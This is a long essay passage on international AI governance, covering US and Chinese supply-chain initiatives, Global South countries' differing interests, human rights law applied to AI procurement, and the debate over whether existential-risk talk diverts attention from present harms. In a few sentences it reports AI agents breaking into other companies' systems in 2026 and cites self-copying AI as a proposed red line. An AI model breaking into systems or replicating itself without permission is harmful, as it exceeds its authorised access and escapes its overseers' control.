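The United States has its own offer, Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. They included Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan also signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

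El Salvador joined less than two weeks before its UN ambassador, Egriselda López, co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The two roles do not legally conflict, and a co-chair is supposed to run the meeting, not argue for one side. But the timing shows that a government can support a universal forum and still seek better terms from a leading producer. Costa Rica did much the same. Its ambassador had helped lead the negotiations that created the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, for which the G77 (2025) thanked her and her Spanish colleague.

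The benefits of Pax Silica for developing countries are still unclear. In July the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. They would support a platform to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, starting with a trial at Panama's ports. This could help a country with a canal or a mine, but it would do little to train teachers or regulators. Several participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. Its members may mainly be hoping to keep their access to American models.

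WAICO, which is based on an agreement that states must ratify, promises work on governance and skills. Pax Silica is based on a political declaration and deals mainly with trade and security. Neither gives its smaller members control over the companies that build frontier AI.

### Four countries with different interests

The label "Global South" hides large differences in wealth and power. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) aligned itself with a G77 statement on AI, although the United Arab Emirates is rich enough to invest in AI on a scale most of the bloc can't approach. Interests also diverge widely among countries without Gulf wealth, such as India, Brazil, Kenya and the small island state of Mauritius.

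| Country | AI industry | Alignments | Stated priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Large software sector, with a hub in Bangalore | BRICS member, G7 guest, outside WAICO | Affordable access, investment, a role between the US and China |
| Brazil | Growing hub in São Paulo | BRICS member, G7 guest, WAICO founder | Fair access and less control by a few wealthy owners |
| Kenya | Smaller sector, still building its legal framework | G7 guest, WAICO founder | UN negotiations, safety and licensing at home |
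| Mauritius | Small economy that mainly applies AI | African Union member, New Delhi endorser | Ports, finance, health, farming and public services |

India can present itself as a host and a supplier. Its summit attracted investment pledges of about $200 billion, and it wants to be a counterweight to the two leading AI powers. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* notes that India did not join WAICO. Its wish to be a counterweight may be one reason, though its rivalry with China would be enough to explain the decision.

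Brazil put more weight on who owns the technology. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said at the BRICS summit he hosted that AI must not be "a privilege for the few", as quoted in D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. Brazil also sent a minister to the WAICO signing, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai group India and Brazil as countries that use sovereignty to shape AI governance, yet the two made different choices about WAICO, the organisation China cares about most.

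Kenya has less industrial weight but an active diplomatic service, and the G77 specifically thanked its delegation when the General Assembly created the UN's two AI bodies. A 2023 Kenyan bill would set up a professional society for robotics and AI and introduce licensing. Okolo and Raji report criticism that the bill is too narrow, lacks effective enforcement and may hold back innovation. A country can therefore resist foreign standards as too burdensome while its own lawmakers propose rules that local companies find hard to meet.

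Mauritius published an AI strategy in 2018, before any other country on the African Union's list of stand-alone national strategies, and its plans include smart ports and maritime traffic management. Such a state can benefit from good AI tools without building a frontier model, but it has little to offer in exchange for them, since it lacks a market like India's or a shipping route like Panama's. Small states also have trouble attending meetings. In April the G77 asked for travel support and for sessions not to overlap, because many of its delegations are small.

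These differences affect how much each government needs the UN. India can host its own summit, and Kazakhstan can deal with Washington and Shanghai in the same summer. Small states without minerals, markets or strategic ports have fewer alternatives, so they have the most to lose if universal forums become less important.

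## International human rights law as the foundation

Human rights lawyers start from what governments have already agreed, whereas the Advisory Body and the G77 ask governments to agree on something new, such as a fund or a fairer way of setting standards. A treaty that forbids arbitrary interference with privacy applies whether a police officer reads someone's letters or a program scans them, so these lawyers see the main job as applying existing law to AI. After the first Global Dialogue, five coalitions of campaign groups used the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) to ask the chairs to acknowledge that international human rights law already covers how people design, sell and use AI systems.

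The core treaties of international human rights law are two covenants that the General Assembly adopted in 1966, one on civil and political rights (life, privacy, free speech, a fair trial) and one on economic, social and cultural rights (health, education, social security). More than 170 states have ratified each, but neither of the two countries that dominate frontier AI has ratified both. China has signed but not ratified the first, and the United States has signed but not ratified the second.

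Rights also make it clearer who has to act. A right has a holder, who can complain, and a duty-bearer, normally a state, which has to answer the complaint, whereas a principle such as "AI should be fair" makes nobody in particular responsible.

### A welfare agency buys a fraud detector

Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software for detecting benefit fraud from a foreign company. The software would combine records of claimants' jobs, housing, schooling and health insurance, and give each person a risk score.

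The state has duties to respect, protect and fulfil its people's rights. To respect them, a benefits agency must not itself violate claimants' privacy. To protect them, the state must stop others from doing so, for instance with a law that forbids the agency's supplier to resell claimants' data. To fulfil the right to social security, the state must run a system that pays people what it owes them.

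Privacy is not an absolute right. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report by the UN's human rights office, OHCHR (A/HRC/48/31), sets out the tests for limiting it. The first is legality, which requires a law that permits the intrusion and specifies in detail when it may happen. A clause that lets the agency "use modern technology" would be too vague. The intrusion must also serve a legitimate aim, such as stopping fraud.

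Necessity is harder to show. The agency has to ask whether the program will work, and whether something less intrusive would work equally well. If comparing claimants' declared income with their tax records catches as much fraud, the agency must not use the health and school records.

Proportionality means weighing what the agency gains against what claimants lose. If 1% of a million claimants are cheating, a program that catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants will flag 8,000 cheats and 49,500 honest people. About six in seven of the people flagged will have done nothing wrong. That may be tolerable if a flag only prompts a clerk to reread the file, but it is very hard to defend if a flag stops the payments. OHCHR adds that a government must consider the combined effect of all its monitoring rather than judge each new tool by itself.

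A program can also fail because it discriminates. In 2020 a Dutch court banned a system for detecting welfare fraud that pooled much the same kinds of data, ruling that it infringed privacy. OHCHR notes that the authorities had aimed it at low-income and minority neighbourhoods, so people came under suspicion partly because of where they lived.

The supplier's obligations come from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles combine the state's duty to protect rights, companies' responsibility to respect them, and the need for remedies when harm occurs. According to *The UN Guiding Principles*, a short guide, the corporate responsibility applies to companies of every size, sector and location. A company needs a policy commitment, a process for remedying harm, and human rights due diligence, the continuing work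 of finding and preventing harm.

Here, due diligence would start before the sale. The supplier would ask what happens to the people its program flags, measure error rates for different groups in the buyer's population, and consult organisations that represent claimants. It would publish the results and keep checking after delivery. OHCHR advises that this use of the program should not go ahead if the supplier finds a serious harm it cannot reduce.

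A small supplier may not be able to do all this. At a consultation on Asian start-ups in Geneva in July 2026, participants pointed out that these firms often depend on large technology companies for their models, data and computing power (Global Network Initiative, *Governing AI Together*, 2026). The supplier might never have been able to examine the most important component of the product it sells.

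A public agency keeps its human rights duties when it buys a program from a supplier. OHCHR wants public bodies to demand information about accuracy and risk, to keep trade secrets from blocking scrutiny, and to avoid systems that could do serious harm and can't be properly audited. In practice, the contract has to include a right to audit, which a small country may struggle to get from a large vendor.

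Finally, a claimant who wrongly loses benefits needs a remedy. The agency should disclose that it used a program, explain the decision, have a person review it and pay back the money. A claimant can take the agency to a local court, but suing the supplier is harder. According to a report to the UN Human Rights Council on corporate accountability, national legal systems focus mainly on business activity and harm within their own territory. Under the Guiding Principles, states should reduce the legal and practical barriers that keep people out of court, as Shift's *Pillar 3* sets out. But a claimant may still have to sue abroad, in another language, over software that the supplier regards as secret.

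### How governments have written rights into AI texts

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* puts human rights and dignity first among its four values. It lists proportionality and doing no harm first among its principles, ahead of safety, fairness, sustainability and privacy. Some passages are unusually specific. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reports that governments agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, that a human being must always bear ultimate responsibility, and that AI should never have legal personality. China accepted the text along with the other member states, but a government can still decide that its own surveillance doesn't count as mass surveillance. UNESCO has followed up mainly by helping countries assess how ready they are to apply the text.

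OHCHR went further in A/HRC/48/31, published two months before UNESCO's members voted. It called on states to ban AI applications that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and to suspend the sale and use of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist. It also called for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public places, such as cameras that identify passers-by by their faces. Authorities could lift it only after showing, among other things, that the technology met data protection standards and had no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. OHCHR cannot make law, however, and many police forces have continued to use facial recognition.

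Part of that advice reappeared in resolution 78/265 of March 2024, in which the UN General Assembly called on states and others to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to rights. In ARTICLE 19's *UN*, a group of civil society organisations strongly commended this wording, especially because it addressed companies as well as states. The wording is narrower than it first appears, because hardly any system is impossible to operate lawfully. Even face recognition has lawful uses, such as unlocking one's own phone. The resolution also has no test for when a risk becomes "undue".

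Six months later, in the Global Digital Compact, governments called on technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence throughout the life cycle of their products. They also recognised OHCHR's advisory service on rights in the digital space. The five coalitions now want states to give the office enough money to run the service.

Only the framework convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature would turn any of this into a new treaty obligation. Each party must assess and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, provide remedies, and consider whether particular uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply fully to public bodies and to companies acting for them, so they would cover the welfare agency and probably its supplier.

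For other companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union will rely on its AI Act. In Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that this choice makes the treaty not especially binding.

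The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition could matter for frontier AI, because an evaluation in which AI agents break into another company's computers, as happened in the summer of 2026, would arguably meet it and lose the exemption.

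The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so all three required member-state ratifications are still missing.

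The treaty's negotiators accepted weaker obligations to attract more countries. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) recounts that many EU governments preferred wide participation to an ambitious text, and that the United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, pressed for flexibility on private companies. So far, the only signatories outside Europe and the Caucasus are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, with none from Africa. A country that took no part in the drafting cannot join until the treaty is in force, and then only if every existing party agrees to invite it. The treaty is therefore a poor model for people who want governance to begin with universal participation, even if its contents are good.

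### Companies, courts and competing rights

Critics of the rights approach say it is weakest against the companies that build AI. Human rights treaties bind states, and the Guiding Principles give companies a responsibility but set no legal penalty for ignoring it. Supporters reply that states can create one. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to identify and prevent serious human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains, and people harmed by a company's failure to do so can sue. The EU adopted a broader due-diligence directive in 2024, but has since limited it to very large companies and delayed its application until 2029.

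These laws impose real duties, but legislators wrote them mainly with factories and mines in mind. They cover a company's supply chain much more extensively than its customers, so they may do more about the cobalt in an AI company's hardware than about how a foreign police force uses the company's software. To try to fill part of this gap, OHCHR has started work with the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility on due diligence for teams that design AI products, and it plans a practical guide for early 2027. The project concentrates on products that companies adapt from existing general-purpose models, so the makers of those models are largely outside its focus.

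International enforcement is weak as well. Expert committees review states' reports and sometimes hear individual complaints, but they cannot compel a government to obey. Independent experts can draw attention to a problem. In June 2026, for example, Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned the Human Rights Council about AI and digital surveillance (GICJ, 2026).

The Advisory Body left one tool of the UN human rights system, formal peer review, out of its recommendations. In the Universal Periodic Review, governments examine the human rights record of every other UN member every few years, and the five coalitions want states to account for their AI policies there. The review relies on states attending, and the United States did not attend its own in November 2025.

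Effective enforcement therefore happens mostly at the national level. The Dutch judges could stop a government program because they were independent and could apply a human rights treaty directly, and because campaigners had the money and expertise to bring the case. Where courts are weak, the same rights give claimants much less protection. This is a reason to include training for judges in AI capacity-building, which participants at the Geneva meetings in July also requested.

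States also disagree about which rights come first. A government worried about terrorism will give security more weight than a privacy regulator would, and both can claim to be applying the proportionality test, because the test does not specify how much weight each consideration should get. In 1993 a world conference in Vienna declared that all human rights are indivisible and interdependent. Diplomats still repeat the phrase, but it does not help a minister decide whether to fund a rural clinic or a data protection authority.

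### Future people and loss of control

International human rights law is less suited to frontier risk than to welfare software. A complaint under a human rights treaty normally needs a victim, and people not yet born cannot file one. Compensation is also worth little after a disaster that destroys the institutions meant to pay it. OHCHR warned in A/HRC/48/31 that AI could have "catastrophic" effects, but it examined policing, public services, employment and online content.

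The best reply comes from the right to life. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in its General Comment No. 36 (2018) that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The committee's comments carry authority but do not bind states as the covenant does.

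The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar duty to a technical hazard in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities of this danger two years earlier, and the court held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. By the same reasoning, if the UN's Scientific Panel clearly describes a danger from AI, governments will find it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it.

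The parallel is limited because the Istanbul report concerned a known gas at a particular site, whereas experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control over AI is. The law sets no probability at which a threat becomes foreseeable. The law's reach is also disputed when harm crosses borders, as it would if a model that a company trained in California endangered people in Malawi. The Human Rights Committee thinks a state must control companies on its territory whose activities have a direct and foreseeable effect on life abroad, but the United States has long held that the covenant protects only people who are both within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction.

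Some advocates are trying to make the rights framework address loss of control more directly. At the Geneva meetings, they called for developers to be required to keep their systems controllable, and Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists a "principle of controllability" among the commitments that participants wanted to advance before the next Dialogue. Nobody has yet turned this principle into a test that an engineer could apply. Human rights law can justify a duty to prevent catastrophe, but it needs technical standards from elsewhere to specify what developers must do.

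The right to science is relevant to both AI safety and access to AI. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights made this a treaty obligation. The covenant also commits its parties to international assistance and cooperation. A government could therefore argue that its people have a claim to useful AI and that richer states should help meet it.

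The same right can support caution. In 2020 the committee that monitors this covenant endorsed precaution where science might cause unacceptable harm. Such harm included serious and irreversible damage and unfairness to future generations, even though they cannot bring a case.

The right gives only limited support to demands for technology. It belongs to individuals, so it does not entitle a government to a fixed share of anyone's chips or models, and the same article of the covenant protects authors' interests in their scientific work. China, the second-largest producer of AI, is a party to the covenant, but the United States, the largest, is not, so China has the firmer legal obligation on this point.

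### Where rights and development pull apart

At the UN, the G77 puts development first, while the five coalitions want states to treat AI governance as "a fundamental human rights issue rather than solely a developmental one". Resolution 78/265 addresses both rights and development, but not equally. The General Assembly's list of decisions begins with closing digital divides and speeding up sustainable development, and its strongest sentence on rights comes in the fifth paragraph. The first Global Dialogue made human rights one of its four themes, but the coalitions complained that discussion of rights was uneven across the other three.

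Arguments from development and from human rights often support the same policy. A fraud detector that wrongly stops people's benefits harms both development and rights. In 1986 the General Assembly tried to join the two by declaring development itself a human right, and only the United States voted against. But in development negotiations, poorer governments tend to make claims on richer ones, whereas under human rights law, people make claims mainly on their own government, which may be the same one that is asking for AI technology.

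One of the five coalitions is the Global South Alliance, so this isn't simply a conflict between rich and poor countries. Still, developing-country governments have some reason to suspect the motives of those who invoke rights. Hoxtell reports that American officials saw the Council of Europe treaty partly as a tool in their rivalry with China, even while working to limit its duties on private companies.

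The disagreement is sharpest over exports. OHCHR wants states to block sales of surveillance technology where the buyer might use it to violate human rights, for example by targeting journalists. That advice clashes with the G77's objection to restrictions on technology flows. If states followed OHCHR's advice, a ministry could lose access to a facial-recognition system because of another government's judgement of its human rights record. Many G77 members want to rule out such outside judgements.

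## The AI ethics and digital justice case

Many AI ethics researchers and digital justice campaigners, like the G77, want to give people outside the rich countries more say over AI, but they trust governments less. They ask who profits from AI and who is harmed by it. They say the people harmed include workers who label training data for low wages, writers whose work companies copied without asking, and residents of towns that have to share water and electricity with data centres. They distrust the summits that began at Bletchley for concentrating on catastrophe, and they doubt the UN's assumption that poorer countries mainly need more AI.

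### The diversion argument

Their best-known claim is that talk of human extinction distracts from harm AI already does, and flatters the companies that build it by making their products seem almost all-powerful. The classic exchange took place in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is an American non-profit that works on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Its letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

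The four objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, released through DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They argued that AI is already causing harm, and that the harm comes from the people and companies that deploy it. They listed worker exploitation, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. In their view, the letter's talk of powerful digital minds encouraged people to blame machines for what their builders had done.

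Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Elon Musk's foundation was the largest donor the institute listed for 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Sarah Myers West, who runs a research group critical of the industry, complained in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks distracts from the regulation and enforcement needed now.

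The argument returned in September 2026, when Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Lennard left open whether the executives believed their warnings, but argued that the warnings were convenient for them either way.

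Gebru is less agnostic. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused the executives of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. A month later, on the podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said the coded message is a promise of utopia if the right people control AI and apocalypse if they don't.

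Some of the evidence fits this account. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards two days before the Democracy Now! interview. The idea that doom is good marketing is harder to defend. Lennard concedes that AI shares fell during the latest round of warnings. Gebru suggested to Duran that companies had stepped up the rhetoric because they planned to go public, but also that they were now using it as an excuse not to. The marketing theory doesn't explain either decision very well if it can be used to explain both.

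Evan Greer, who directs a digital rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance, holds that a warning can be both self-serving and true. In Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Greer distrusts the executives but believes them that the technology is dangerous, and wants strict regulation that deals with existing harm and prevents more. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, accepts some safety concerns but calls claims of extinction unsubstantiated. According to the institute's *Press* page, she considers the established field of risk assessment, which has its own standards and methods, a better guide.

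The 2023 reply is weakest where it treats dangerous AI as a fantasy. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell worked when she criticised the pause letter. Gebru still stresses that AI is unreliable, but an unreliable program that can break into a company's servers is more worrying than a reliable one.

### Algorithmic colonialism

A broader version of the argument concerns the neglected harms that AI does to poorer countries. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued in "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" (2020) that Western technology companies were coming to dominate African societies as colonial powers once had, but through software instead of force. Birhane wrote that the companies' products, though presented as help, crowd out local ones and leave the continent dependent on foreign infrastructure.

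Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, two of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, gave a specific example in "Decolonial AI" the same year. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had tested its methods on voters in Kenya and Nigeria, where data protection law was weak. "Decolonial AI" describes this as "ethics dumping", which means moving risky or unethical work to places with fewer rules.

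Colonial powers ruled by force, whereas a Kenyan ministry can in principle cancel a software contract. The comparison is therefore strongest where a ministry can't realistically cancel, for instance because its records are in a format only one supplier's products can read.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) connects this thinking to the debate over extinction. Without dismissing existential risk, it questions why that risk should come first and whose lives people have in mind when they put it there. It argues that the fears of wealthy groups in the North attract more investment into the digital economy while people in formerly colonised countries bear the burden. One of its examples of a more immediate danger is political misinformation in Kenya, which was already a problem before large language models made it cheaper to produce.

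### What two coalitions asked of the UN

During preparations for the first Global Dialogue, two civil society coalitions turned these complaints into demands. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a written submission of 7 May, asks for the "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing and deploying AI. In environmental law, precaution means governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger. Applying this to AI would move the burden of proof towards developers. The forum wants an independent mechanism to require risk assessments before anyone uses a high-risk system, and to audit companies and public bodies along the whole supply chain afterwards.

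The forum considers voluntary safety commitments a failure and wants binding standards of public accountability. It bases this position partly on the International AI Safety Report 2026, part of a series that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The coalition uses this evidence even though it thinks debates on AI safety favour the industry.

Anyone who adopts the precautionary principle for welfare software will also find it hard to reject it for frontier models, a commitment the forum may not have intended. People usually invoke precaution against dangers that are uncertain, possibly irreversible and potentially enormous, and loss of control over AI is such a danger.

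A second difficulty is that the forum wants innovation choices to rest on "the full sovereignty of all nations and peoples", but a country with full sovereignty could ignore a binding standard. The G77's demands contain the same conflict.

The forum proposes a publicly financed "CERN for AI". CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states contribute roughly in line with their national income. Unlike CERN, the AI version would have research centres in many places, coordinated by a central hub. The forum argues that private investors avoid projects with high risks and low returns, which include much of the infrastructure developing countries need. The submission gives no budget. It also calls for common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle that richer states owe more, to be a basic norm of AI governance.

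Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), submitted a week earlier, gives priority to agreed "AI red lines" for applications whose risks to human rights, democracy and society make them unacceptable. The alliance also wants states to work out how moratoria on such systems would operate in practice. The submission does not list the applications, so states could easily accept the idea and then argue for years about whether, say, face recognition at a border is over the line.

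The alliance asks the Dialogue to move beyond the "narrow focus on 'AI safety'" of past summits and address harms that people in the Global South already experience, such as exploitation in data work. It also chose safe, secure and trustworthy AI as one of its four priorities, so its objection is to how narrowly safety has been defined. The alliance holds that a system that works as its engineers intended can still be untrustworthy if nobody outside the company can hold them to account.

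Both coalitions also object to being treated as one "stakeholder" among many. The alliance points out that a campaign group and a technology company do not have equal power just because the UN puts them in the same category. The forum wants at least half the session time to go to people who do not represent governments, a demand that few foreign ministries are likely to accept.

### Access as a goal

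The two submissions seek funding to build AI capability in the Global South, but not everyone in this camp thinks more AI would help. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, reviewed the first Dialogue in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). They credit the organisers with consulting widely, since more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. They mainly criticise what they call "techno-developmentalism", the assumption that access to AI is good in itself and that a country with little of it has a gap to fill.

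This assumption obscures two questions. The first is whether AI works in the projects governments want it for. The G77's test for the Dialogue covers only inputs, such as finance and technology. A ministry could receive all of these, install software that reads chest X-rays in every district hospital, and still not see more patients recover, because the hospitals have run out of drugs.

The other question is who benefits if AI does spread. A government that subsidises access to a foreign model sends public money to a foreign company, which may also receive its citizens' data. The Global Digital Justice Forum calls a related danger "adverse incorporation", in which closing the AI divide ties poorer countries more closely to an economy that disadvantages them. A country might, for example, gain thousands of data-labelling jobs by giving companies cheap land, tax breaks and water.

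Aneja and Gupta also complain that neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel's report paid enough attention to who causes the harms they discuss. A phrase like "the concentration of AI development" doesn't identify a company or anyone else as responsible, so no one has to respond. They also note that the Dialogue largely left out AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. The General Assembly had deliberately excluded military AI from the Dialogue's terms, but those terms did not prevent governments from discussing surveillance.

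Their remedy is to separate questions that need more debate from harms that researchers have already documented. For documented harms, they want mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for companies and governments. They would also give regulators and campaigners tools such as procurement standards and an incident-reporting system.

Among critics of access, some would build a public alternative, some prefer small local tools, and some would often do without AI altogether. The Global Digital Justice Forum wants international public money for research centres and favours models that are "fair and frugal". In Satyanarayana (2026), *Timnit Gebru*, Gebru praised Te Hiku Media, a small organisation in New Zealand that builds tools for language revitalisation on a modest budget. Bender's lecture slides, Bender (2026), *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, go further and advise humanities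 scholars to resist calls to use AI in teaching and research.

The criticism of access is convincing as a demand for evidence, but less convincing as a reason to hold back. Professors in Seattle lose little by declining to use a chatbot, but a clinic with no specialist may lose more by going without a good diagnostic program, and its patients should have a say in that choice. Small tools also leave some problems unsolved, since a community that builds an excellent speech recogniser for its own language is no safer from a cyberattack that someone else carries out with a frontier model.

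### Testing the diversion claim

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the diversion argument into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, for example, or makes technology executives more prominent. Each supposed effect supports the argument only if it occurs, results from talk of extinction, and distracts people from present harms. The paper finds weaknesses throughout. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment, and it may explain the surge of fear as well. Companies also have commercial reasons to worry about immediate harms, which damage their brands.

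The best direct evidence comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

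The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the diversion claim were right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Measured again in Study 3 |
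|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1), significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. The only result that supports the diversion claim is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which had 3,000 participants. It did not recur in Study 3, which had 4,800. Participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

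These results count heavily against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about governments, which have to divide limited staff and money between the two kinds of risk, whereas participants could rate both nine out of ten. The experiments also measured opinions straight after a single reading, and none took place in the Global South. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

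Much of the evidence about institutions is testimony. Rights advocates, some of whom had gone into exile, wrote in an open letter on the website of the campaign group Free Press that consultations on the risks of new technology treat their concerns as negligible because the advocates discuss "real and present danger and not science fiction". They are well placed to know how officials treated them, but not the officials' reasons for doing so.

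Governments' record is mixed. The Bletchley and Seoul summits concentrated on the most advanced models, so the critics have a fair case there. But in 2024, when talk of extinction was already common, the European Union adopted an AI Act that bans social scoring and regulates AI in hiring, and the Council of Europe opened its human rights treaty for signature. By the New Delhi meeting of February 2026, the summit series had shifted its focus away from catastrophic risk. Lennard's own examples, the campaigns against data centres and AI in schools, also grew while the warnings were getting louder. Governments might have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, but no study has shown that they would have.

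### The reply from safety researchers

People who worry about catastrophe have answers to this. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to an editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone amounts to about eight million expected deaths. Critics can fairly respond that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and that this method favors whoever tells the most frightening story. The argument justifies studying the risk, but it doesn't show how much of a limited budget the risk should get.

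Another reply is that the danger is no longer distant. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). If Christiano is right, the contrast between present harms and future risks no longer makes sense, and people in poor countries have as much reason to worry as anyone else.

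The two kinds of danger may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other catastrophes more likely or more severe. For instance, a public that no longer believes what it sees online would be harder to protect in a pandemic. On this view, reducing misinformation could also reduce existential risk. The paper describes possible mechanisms but does not estimate how much they matter.

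Experts as a whole have varied concerns about AI and do not divide neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them, compared with the 12.5% that random choices would have given each risk. The centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%) came next, followed by dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality, which tied at 21.6%.

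### Shared demands

The two groups have agreed on some measures from the start. The pause letter of 2023 asked for audits, legal liability for AI harms, and watermarking of synthetic media. *Stochastic Parrots* had already proposed watermarking, and its authors said they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including this one, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Later that year Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, cited an expert group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

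More recently, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Pause AI, along with American unions of teachers and actors, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), about keeping humans in charge of AI. Red lines are another shared demand. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists and public figures, many worried about catastrophe, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Its examples included mass surveillance, which the Global South Alliance would recognise as a human rights issue, and AI that can copy itself without permission, which the alliance did not mention.

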